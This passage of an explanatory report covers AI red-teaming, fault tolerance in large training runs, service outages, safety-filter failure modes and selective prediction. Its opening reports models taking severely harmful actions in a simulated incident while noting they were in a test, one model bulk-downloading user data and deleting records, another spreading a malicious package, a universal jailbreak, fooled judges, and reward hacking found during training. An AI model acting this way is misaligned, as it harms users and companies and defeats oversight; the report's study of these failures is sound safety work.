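Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the same kinds of behaviour about 30% of the time. Anthropic designed this test after the incident, so the improvement doesn't show how the models would behave in a situation that nobody has foreseen.

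It is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse outside it. In the real incident, Mythos 5 also repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. A model's statement that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

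Testing can also do harm. During these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records, and 15 outside systems installed a malicious package from Mythos 5. The models' instructions had not stated which systems they were allowed to attack, although stating this is a basic step in any exercise. Human red-teamers are also at risk because they may have to read a lot of disturbing material, so Microsoft's team recommends letting them step away from the work and giving them mental health support.

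Finally, a red-team finding improves security only if someone acts on it. At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams repair them, so each finding needs an owner and a deadline. LiteLLM's unrevoked key shows what can happen after an incomplete repair. In the case Help Net Security describes, the person who found attacks on Meta's Llama Scout had not checked whether later versions resisted them.

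### Why a failed test is stronger evidence

Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. The warning is fair when a company announces that experts tested its model but leaves out how long they had, what they were allowed to try and what they found. A reader can't calculate even the simple upper limit without the number of attempts.

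Defenders of red-teaming can accept this and still argue that an exercise is useful when an attack succeeds. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can't prove a defence robust, and that testers should try as hard as they can to break it. One confirmed success disproves a claim that the attack is impossible, even if the exercise was short and narrow. The owner can then study how the attack worked, repair the cause and try the attack again. Anthropic, for example, redesigned its safeguards after the government testers found a single universal jailbreak.

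A reported success may not be real, because automated judges make mistakes and attackers can sometimes fool them the same way they fool the model. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, the only reported success turned out to be a grading error. A person should also check how serious a success is, since a model may produce text that sounds dangerous but is wrong.

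OpenAI also used GPT-Red's successful attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise without the protections around the model, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against the earlier models in the same test. This is good evidence that finding failures helped, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 is safe against other attackers, because it was trained on attacks from the same model used to test it.

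## How do long training runs survive hardware failures?

A training cluster breaks down regularly even when no one is attacking it. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every 3.1 hours. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and GPU memory caused 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Some later papers give an interval of about 2.8 hours, which includes 47 planned stops for maintenance and changes to the run.

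### Why one failed GPU stops thousands

A model of this size doesn't fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds part of the weights and the training algorithm's records for that part. If a GPU fails, the GPUs that depend on its results can't finish the step. Training is synchronous, meaning all GPUs take each step together, so the rest of the cluster waits too. The communication software usually fixes the list of GPUs when the job starts, so it can't simply drop the failed one.

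Traditionally, the operator stops the whole job, replaces the faulty machine, reconnects all the GPUs, loads the last checkpoint on all of them and repeats the work done since that checkpoint. Stopping and restarting the job is also awkward because the data centre's power consumption can change by tens of megawatts at once when tens of thousands of GPUs go idle or start up together.

Individual GPUs are fairly reliable. At Llama 3's rate, a single GPU, with its share of the server and network, would run for almost six years between interruptions. But the time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, so a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes (3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000).

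Other clusters have had better or worse interruption rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about one every 2.6 hours if each server held eight GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a much worse Meta figure for smaller jobs, and *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection for a very large cluster.

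| Source of the rate | GPUs | Time between failures | Same rate per GPU at 100,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| Smaller Meta jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Projection | 131,072 | 14 minutes | 18 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The highest failure rate in the table is ten times the lowest, so an operator should measure its own cluster's rate before relying on someone else's figures.

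### How often should a run save its state?

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let *T* be the time between checkpoints, *C* the time that training pauses for each save, and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it costs *T*/2 of repeated work, once in every *M*. Together:

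share of time lost = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, so −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, which gives:

*T* = √(2*CM*)

At this interval the two time losses are equal and add up to √(2*C*/*M*). With *C* = 1 minute and *M* = 3.1 hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the run loses about 10% of its time. With *M* = 30 minutes, the best interval is about 8 minutes and the loss is 26%.

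Restarting costs extra. If each restart takes a time *R*, the run loses a further share *R*/*M*, however often it saves.

| Pause for each save | Time between failures | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | With a 1-minute restart | With a 10-minute restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% | 11% | 16% |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 29% | 59% |
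| 1 second | 3.1 hours | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 second | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 3.3% | 6.7% | 37% |

Shortening each save's pause from a minute to a second cuts the loss from saving and repeated work by a factor of nearly eight (√60). On the larger cluster, ten-minute restarts alone still waste a third of the time. The formula ignores failures during a save or restart, so it is only a rough guide when failures are very frequent.

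The pause can be much shorter than the time it takes to write the file, because a system can quickly copy the state into ordinary memory and move it elsewhere while training continues. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports a test on 16,384 GPUs in which this shortened the pause from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds. The system could then save after every step while losing less than 1% of its speed.

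*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving every five to ten minutes on 512 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, such a cluster would run for about four days between interruptions, and the formula gives a best interval of almost two hours if each save takes one minute. The shorter interval makes sense if saving hardly interrupts training or if the cluster fails much more often.

### Finding the fault and restarting quickly

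Before a job can restart, the operator has to find the faulty machine. A GPU that hangs may produce no error message, and by default the other GPUs wait about ten minutes before timing out. ByteDance's system checks the hardware every few seconds and detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30.

If a job hangs and these checks find nothing, the system compares what the training processes on each machine are executing. Most healthy machines will be at the same point in the program, so the outliers indicate where the fault is. The system then removes the whole group of machines containing the outliers. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, this was typically eight machines, of which only one or two were faulty. Removing a few healthy machines wastes less GPU time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a precise diagnosis.

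ByteDance uses past failure rates to calculate how many spare machines would be enough 99% of the time, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. Because it might have to remove a group of machines together, it keeps backup checkpoints in the memory of machines outside that group. With these measures, a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. In 19 large jobs, restarting without replacing hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and going back to an older version of the training code resolved another 9.2%.

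Kim and colleagues focus on failures that leave the GPUs working. They found that recovery on 64 GPUs took 88 seconds even with checkpoints in memory and spares already partly set up, with 53 of those seconds spent repeating lost work. Their system, Leto, uses a separate program to keep the model's state in GPU memory, so the state survives if the training program crashes. A second training program, prepared in advance on the same GPUs, then takes over. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems. It falls back on ordinary checkpoints if a GPU needs repair.

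### Restarting only the part that failed

Restarting the whole job becomes impractical at about 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to ten minutes, partly because reconnecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds for 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. If a failure happens every 18 minutes, only 8 of those minutes (44%) are useful.

Meta therefore divided the cluster into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts. The other 11 continue training, and the returning replica copies the current state from them. Assuming that the whole cluster stalls for three minutes and then runs with 11 replicas for seven, the useful share is:

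(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

This figure is calculated from one short test, in which the failure stalled the cluster for about three minutes and the replica's return added about 100 seconds. The three-minute total in the calculation therefore seems to depend on two repairs that should save 90 seconds, which Meta had not yet tested at full scale. With the stalls Meta measured, the result would be about 72%, still far better than 44%.

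When a replica is missing, some training steps also use less data. In experiments on 256 GPUs, Meta found no clear effect on the finished model, even when three replicas failed at once. The models in those experiments were far smaller than the one in the large test, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Google does something similar with its own accelerators, called TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that a local failure now delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and that training continues at about 97% of full speed while the failed part recovers. Flexible wiring makes spares easier to use. In Google's newest training machine, optical switches can connect any of 144 blocks of 64 chips (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, 2026). The machine can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each with 16 blocks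 in reserve.

Another approach has several groups of GPUs process the same data, so that a failure doesn't interrupt the training step. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a version for up to 600,000 GPUs that finished training 40 to 50% sooner than traditional replication. This version still needs two to three times the usual computation, so it is worthwhile only if restarts would otherwise take up most of the time.

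| Run or system | Processors | Time spent training usefully | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | Over 90% | Measured over 54 days |
| ByteDance | 9,600 GPUs | Up to 97% | Measured over three months |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | Measured in a recurring job |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% | Measured over the run |
| Meta's replicas | 98,000 GPUs | 80% | Calculated from one short test |
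| Leto | 131,072 GPUs | Over 95% | Simulated |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the companies use different hardware and may count useful time differently. *FailBench* (2026) compares eight recovery methods on identical hardware. It uses only eight GPUs, so it can show which designs halt but not how much time a large cluster loses to a failure.

### When a chip calculates wrongly

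All these systems react to failures that have been detected, but in silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. During its run on about 32,000 GPUs, Meta found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-PRISM* that such faults can come from ageing or from manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. A chip can therefore pass its tests before a run and start making mistakes later.

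Operators regularly report silent corruption. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected it to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions to it, or one every nine days. In a later run, Meta traced all 37 interruptions with numerical causes of this kind to seven servers. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports that a detector called AEGIS found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours. The real rate may be higher, since these counts include only detected corruption.

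One wrong number can spread to the whole model, because the cluster combines every GPU's results into a shared update. Sometimes the error is obvious because a calculation returns "not a number", the code for an undefined result, which spreads to everything computed from it. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, may also jump. But *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that the largest immediate error isn't necessarily the most harmful. Some errors fade as training continues, while others push later updates in the wrong direction and make the finished model worse without a visible jump in the loss.

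The defence with the least overhead is to watch for sudden changes in training signals and repeat the latest step when one appears. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. It can't catch errors that change the signals too little to stand out.

Repeating every calculation and comparing the results would catch far more errors, but would roughly double the computation needed for training. AEGIS therefore runs a light check for signs of corruption, followed by a more thorough check only when the first finds some. This slowed training by 0.86%.

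Operators can also give each machine a small training job with a known answer. The job has to be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives exactly the same output, so any difference indicates a fault. Meta had to switch off some speed optimizations to achieve this. Google runs tests on idle machines and has built a self-test into its newest chips. These tests can miss faults that appear only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only 70% of the faulty hardware.

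If such tests find nothing, ByteDance replays a shortened version of the real job on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The operator splits them into six groups of four neighbours, and the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. The operator then regroups them by taking every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, so it is the faulty one. The method takes two rounds however large the cluster is. It works only if the fault reappears during the replay and a single machine is to blame, which ByteDance says is usually the case.

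Diagnosis remains slow. ByteDance's system took 71 minutes on average to resolve a "not a number" error, compared with about a minute and a half for the most common GPU error. Meta's investigations of its seven bad servers took several hours to several days.

### Going back before the fault

After a crash, the operator restarts from the newest checkpoint, but if the fault silently corrupted the run, that checkpoint may already contain the damage, especially if the system saves after every step and overwrites the previous copy. The operator then has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat everything since, so the amount of lost work depends mainly on how long the fault went unnoticed. According to Google's report on Gemini 2.5, finding the faulty machine took many hours in earlier runs, after which Google had to replay a large number of possibly corrupt steps.

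Developers can also restore a checkpoint when no hardware has failed, to undo something the model has learned. Anthropic did this in a three-day rollback of Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking. Repeating the same training steps would probably have taught the model the same behavior, so Anthropic also changed the defective training environments before continuing.

Operators need to keep older checkpoints for such cases, which takes a lot of storage. Meta's replica system writes a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so about 130 accumulate in three days. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, each checkpoint would take nearly 6 terabytes if the training algorithm's records are six times as large as the weights, the ratio ByteDance gives. An operator could keep every checkpoint from the last day and one per day from the previous two months, about 100 in all.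 But a long archive conflicts with RAND's advice to keep few copies of the weights.

Even a complete archive of checkpoints helps only if someone notices the fault while a clean checkpoint still exists. Anthropic did not detect reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training, when returning to a clean checkpoint could have meant repeating much of the work. If the fault was in the data from the first day, the only clean state may be the untrained model. Regularly testing saved checkpoints, for behaviour as well as numerical errors, limits how much training is lost to faults the tests can detect. An operator who tests daily has to repeat little more than a day's training after such a fault.

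## How does an AI service keep running, or recover, when part of it fails?

A training run can stop, go back to a checkpoint and repeat the lost work. But users are waiting for a chatbot or coding agent to respond, so its operator has to work around a failed part within seconds. Most methods for doing this are older than AI. Each deals with a particular kind of fault, and several can also make a fault worse.

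### Replicas, health checks and time limits

Operators run several replicas of the model on separate hardware so that one broken server doesn't stop the service, and a load balancer spreads requests across them. As in training, one broken chip can disable a whole replica. A new replica has to load its weights before it can answer requests, so spares need to be running already.

The load balancer also sends each replica a health check every few seconds and stops sending requests to any replica that fails several in a row. The simplest check only confirms that the program responds, so an inference engine can pass it even when its GPU has hung. A better check sends a short prompt and passes only if the model generates an answer.

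Some broken parts never return an error and keep the caller waiting. A time limit ends the wait, but one long enough for an answer that takes minutes would leave users waiting just as long for a dead server. Because answers arrive in pieces, operators can set one limit on the wait for the first token and another on the gap between tokens.

### How retries turn a small fault into an outage

Retrying a failed request helps after a brief, random fault such as a lost connection, but it makes an overload worse because every retry adds to the load.

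Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 90, which it handles in order of arrival. The programs sending them give up after 10 seconds. The service then freezes for 20 seconds. When it resumes, 1,800 requests are waiting, and by the time it answers each one, the sender has given up. The queue shrinks by only 10 requests a second, so new requests keep timing out for another 80 seconds, bringing the total to 100 seconds of failures from a 20-second freeze.

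Now suppose every program retries each request once after giving up on it. While all requests are failing, the service receives 180 a second but can answer only 100, so the queue grows by 80 a second. The service never recovers by itself, even though nothing is broken any more. Retries at several levels multiply. If three programs in a chain each make up to three attempts, one user's request can cause 27 calls to the last part.

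The usual remedy is to lengthen the delay between retries, for example to 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and add a random amount so that thousands of programs don't all retry at the same moment. Delays only postpone the load, so operators also cap the number of retries. In the example, a cap of 10% of normal traffic would keep the load at 99 requests a second, just under capacity. The service should also drop requests whose senders have given up. An agent that repeats a payment after a timeout may pay twice, unless each payment carries a unique number that lets the bank's system recognize the duplicate.

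Circuit breakers handle parts that stay broken. After, say, five failures in a row, the calling program stops calling the part for 30 seconds and immediately returns an error or a substitute response. It then makes one trial call and resumes normal calls if that succeeds. This gives the failing part time to recover, and users don't wait for a timeout.

When demand exceeds capacity, a service can refuse the excess at the gateway, before it uses any GPU time, so that the requests it accepts finish in time. A question about a 300-page document takes far more computation than a one-line question, so an AI service can measure demand better by counting tokens than by counting requests. The standard refusal is error code 429, which means "too many requests". OpenAI (2026) reported that its coding tool Codex wrongly returned this code during an incident of about two and a quarter hours in June 2026.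 Users could easily have concluded that they had used up their allowance.

### When redirected traffic spreads the failure

Replicas help only if those left after a failure can carry the whole load. Imagine 100 servers that each run at 80% of capacity. If 14 are out of service, the other 86 run at 93%, and a 10% rise in traffic then puts them at 102%. If one of them then fails, its share moves to the rest, which are already overloaded.

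A similar failure occurred on 12 November 2026 in the gateway servers that carry traffic for Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, and traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to this gateway about 15 hours earlier. A software defect from July also made the servers freeze under certain loads. The system redirected requests from frozen servers to healthy ones, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers were unresponsive.

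IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes and that some British hospitals cancelled operations. Barriers that should have kept the failure inside one group of servers did not work. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), recovery was slow because engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and put it back. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and separate shares of gateway capacity. Holding messages in queues and retrying delivery saved the email. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages.

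### Smaller models, staged releases and rollback

If the main model is overloaded or down, the service can switch to a smaller fallback model that needs less hardware. Users get weaker answers, which is usually better than getting none if the service tells them about the switch. Switching is riskier when an agent is halfway through a long task, because the smaller model may misinterpret the larger one's work. The fallback needs the same filters and access limits as the main model. It also needs regular testing so that people find its faults before an outage.

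Many outages begin with a change. In one incident, OpenAI introduced a configuration incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use, which disrupted logins, conversations and image generation. Operators limit such damage by releasing a change to perhaps 1% of users first and comparing their error rates with everyone else's. This test group must be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the group must send about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. The group must also encounter the conditions that trigger the fault. Microsoft had rolled out its defective gateway code over several weeks without noticing a problem, and its load tests used older hardware.

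Automated maintenance needs the same caution. In February 2026, a cleanup program at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' network addresses, according to Haranas (2026), *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. A limit on how many blocks one job can remove would have stopped it early.

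If a change goes wrong, the operator can roll back to the last working version. Microsoft did this in October 2025 after a faulty configuration disabled much of the network that delivers content for its Azure cloud. The company blocked all further changes and reloaded the old configuration in phases to avoid overloading servers as they returned, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. The outage lasted eight hours. In November 2026, rolling back the code was not enough, because the frozen servers also needed restarts and repairs.

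### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A request to a chatbot may pass through a login service, a gateway, a filter, an inference engine and a database. If the request needs all five and each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, then all five are working 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%. A fault in another component can make the service unusable even when the engine works. In one Claude outage, Anthropic restored most existing chats while a second fault still kept people from signing in, and it advised users not to sign out, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude is having a major breakdown today*.

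Replicas raise availability because the service stops only if all of them fail. Two independent replicas that each work 99% of the time are both down 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, so the service is available 99.99% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the same fault can take down both replicas, just as sandbox layers add less protection when they share a flaw.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Availability | Downtime in 30 days |
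| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five parts in series, 99.9% each | 0.999⁵ | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| One replica | 0.99 | 99% | 7.2 hours |
| Two independent replicas, 99% each | 1 − 0.01² | 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| Two replicas, shared fault 0.1% of the time | 0.999 × 0.9999 | 99.89% | 48 minutes |
| Three replicas, same shared fault | 0.999 × 0.999999 | 99.90% | 43 minutes |

With the shared fault, adding a third replica prevents only about four minutes of downtime a month. Replicas that are far apart can also fail together. Haranas reports that drone strikes in March 2026 caused outages at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

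An uptime target of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. On 23 November 2026, Claude had errors across many models for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). If every request had failed, that incident alone would have lowered the month's uptime to 99.82%. But only some users had problems, and status pages count partial outages differently, so a published uptime percentage means little without the rule for calculating it. Statuspage, the Atlassian product behind Anthropic's status page, by default counts a partial outage as 30% of a full one and ignores "degraded performance". If the 78 minutes were labelled a partial outage, the month's uptime would be 99.95%.

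User complaints provide an outside measure of how often AI services fail. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which reports about an AI service exceeded ten times its normal volume, and found 6 in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for 2. The overall rise is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison between services is weak because a service that normally gets few complaints needs fewer additional ones to exceed the threshold.

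### When the service stays up and the answers get worse

Availability figures don't measure answer quality. In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse while the service kept running, and parts of the problem lasted for weeks.

Starting on 5 August, the routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. Most requests still reached the right servers, but about 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

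The setting that put foreign characters into answers went live on 25 August. Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic said a rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours before the company reversed it. This was apparently the same fault, and it kept affecting Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it fixed what it thought was the cause, a mismatch between calculations at different levels of precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a compiler bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact method that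 is slightly slower.

Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first and running benchmarks, but it says it relied too much on noisy tests. For example, if a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, its score varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. A fault that spoils 0.8% of the answers lowers the score by about 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. After the incident, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

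Quality fell again in the spring of 2026, this time because of the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude became forgetful |
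| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | One test showed a 3% drop |

The inference engines were working normally, so tests of the engines alone would have found nothing. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers, and it will put changes that might reduce intelligence through a period of observation before releasing them gradually. In both episodes, users noticed the decline before the company could confirm it, a good reason to treat complaints as a monitoring signal.

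### A second provider with the same supplier

A company that depends on one AI provider can arrange to switch to another when the first fails, but this works only if the two don't fail together. On 18 November 2025, a file used by Cloudflare's bot filter grew past a size limit and crashed the software that handled its customers' traffic. Many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time because both relied on Cloudflare, so a customer using one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

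It is less clear why Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within about an hour and a half on 3 September 2026. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed its computing centre in Memphis and apologized to its "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre there, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, so a common cause is plausible, but Anthropic has mentioned only an infrastructure issue and nobody has confirmed the link.

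ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour later. OpenAI attributed it to its own routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour, but a second period of errors followed, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* relays speculation that users of Claude and Grok had all moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's more specific explanation makes this unnecessary, but a backup that many other customers have also chosen may still lack capacity when they all need it. The code editor Cursor had several providers but still had problems that day, which it blamed on the Grok and Claude faults, as IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* notes.

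An outage at a shared supplier doesn't always take down the whole service. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that Microsoft's outage affected. The outage disrupted the connections between Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft 365, but Claude's login failures on 13 November seem to have had a separate cause, according to Newsbricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026).

A customer choosing a backup should ask each provider which data centres and networks it depends on, and reserve capacity in advance if the work is important. The customer should also send the backup some real requests every day, because a prompt refined for one model may work badly on another. The cheapest independent backup may be a small open model on the customer's own machine, or a procedure that staff can follow without AI.

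### When the safety filter stops responding

A safety filter can crash or time out like any other part. Whether the service should then fail closed or fail open depends on how much harm each would do. Suppose *h* is the share of requests that the filter would have rightly stopped, *H* the average harm if one of them gets through, and *D* the average harm of refusing a legitimate request. Failing closed does less harm when:

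*h* × *H* > (1 − *h*) × *D*

For an assistant that can transfer money, *D* is small, perhaps $1, because most payments can wait an hour. A fraudulent transfer might cost $20,000 and be impossible to reverse. On these invented figures, failing closed is better if more than about one request in 20,000 is fraudulent. The normal value of *h* is too low for this calculation, because an attacker who knows that the tool fails open has a reason to overload the filter and send the fraudulent request while it is down. The tool should stop all transfers when the filter fails, though it could still show account balances.

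At a medical helpline, a refusal can be as harmful as a bad answer, because the person asking may have chest pain. If the helpline's safety filter fails but dangerous answers are rare even without it, refusing everyone is likely to do more harm than answering everyone. The operator can avoid both by showing the emergency number, passing callers to a nurse and offering texts that doctors have approved in advance, none of which needs the filter. The operator has to prepare these alternatives before the filter fails and make sure they don't run on the same servers.

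AI companies disclose much more about how accurately their filters work than about what happens when a filter doesn't respond. Cloudflare is an exception, though its filter deals with bots, not harmful answers. After another outage in December 2025, it said that components with a corrupt configuration would use the last good one or let traffic through unscored, and that some services would probably let customers choose. Microsoft has documented that its Azure OpenAI service fails open. If the content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response includes an error notice. Customers who need the service to fail closed must write software that checks for this notice and withholds any answer that carries it.

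## How can a system stay safe when the model's output is wrong?

A model can give a wrong answer while every server, network and filter works normally. A medical model may misread a scan, or a driving system may mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Health checks don't catch these errors because nothing has broken, and a spare replica of the model would probably make the same mistake. Designers can have the model abstain on cases it is likely to get wrong, let a simpler program take over, bring the system to a stop, or call a person.

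### Passing on uncertain cases

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its confidence score is above a threshold. It passes all other cases to a person or another system. Suppose a model decides 10,000 insurance claims and gets 800 wrong, an error rate of 8%. The operator then starts sending the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores to people, and these contain 500 of the errors. The model makes 300 errors in the remaining 8,000 claims, or 3.75%. People have to decide 2,000 claims, including 1,500 that the model would have got right.

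Researchers call the share of cases the model answers its coverage, which is 80% here. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out the best trade-off between the cost of errors and the cost of rejecting cases. In a simple version, let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of passing the case on. Answering costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, so the model should answer when this is less than *R*:

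*p* > 1 − *R*/*E*

If a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $100, the model should answer only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right.

This rule requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 95% of answers scored 95% are right. But an operator who wants to pass on just the worst 2,000 cases only needs the scores to be in the right order, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out. If a model reports 99% for nearly all its right answers and 97% for nearly all its wrong ones, it is badly overconfident, but a 98% threshold still separates the two groups well.

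Operators can choose a threshold by testing the model on cases with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes a method that calculates, for each possible threshold, the error rate among the accepted answers and an upper limit on that rate that allows for chance. It then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most cases while keeping the upper limit below a chosen rate. The test set has to be fairly large. The error rate is 3.75% for both 300 errors in 8,000 answers and 3 errors in 80, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 4.1% for the larger set and about 9.4% for the smaller one.

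A promised error rate may also refer to either all cases or only those the model answers. In the insurance example, the model wrongly decides 3% of all claims but 3.75% of the claims it answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that some methods limit only errors as a share of all cases. A model that answered 100 of 10,000 claims and got all 100 wrong would meet a 1% limit of that kind.

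### When a confidence score misleads

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the test cases. A model trained on adult scans may give a confident but wrong reading of a child's scan, because its confidence score reflects patterns that don't apply to children. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites research in which the raw confidence of question-answering models became unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A separate program trained to predict the errors did better when its training included some unfamiliar examples, but this helps only with the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone thought to include.

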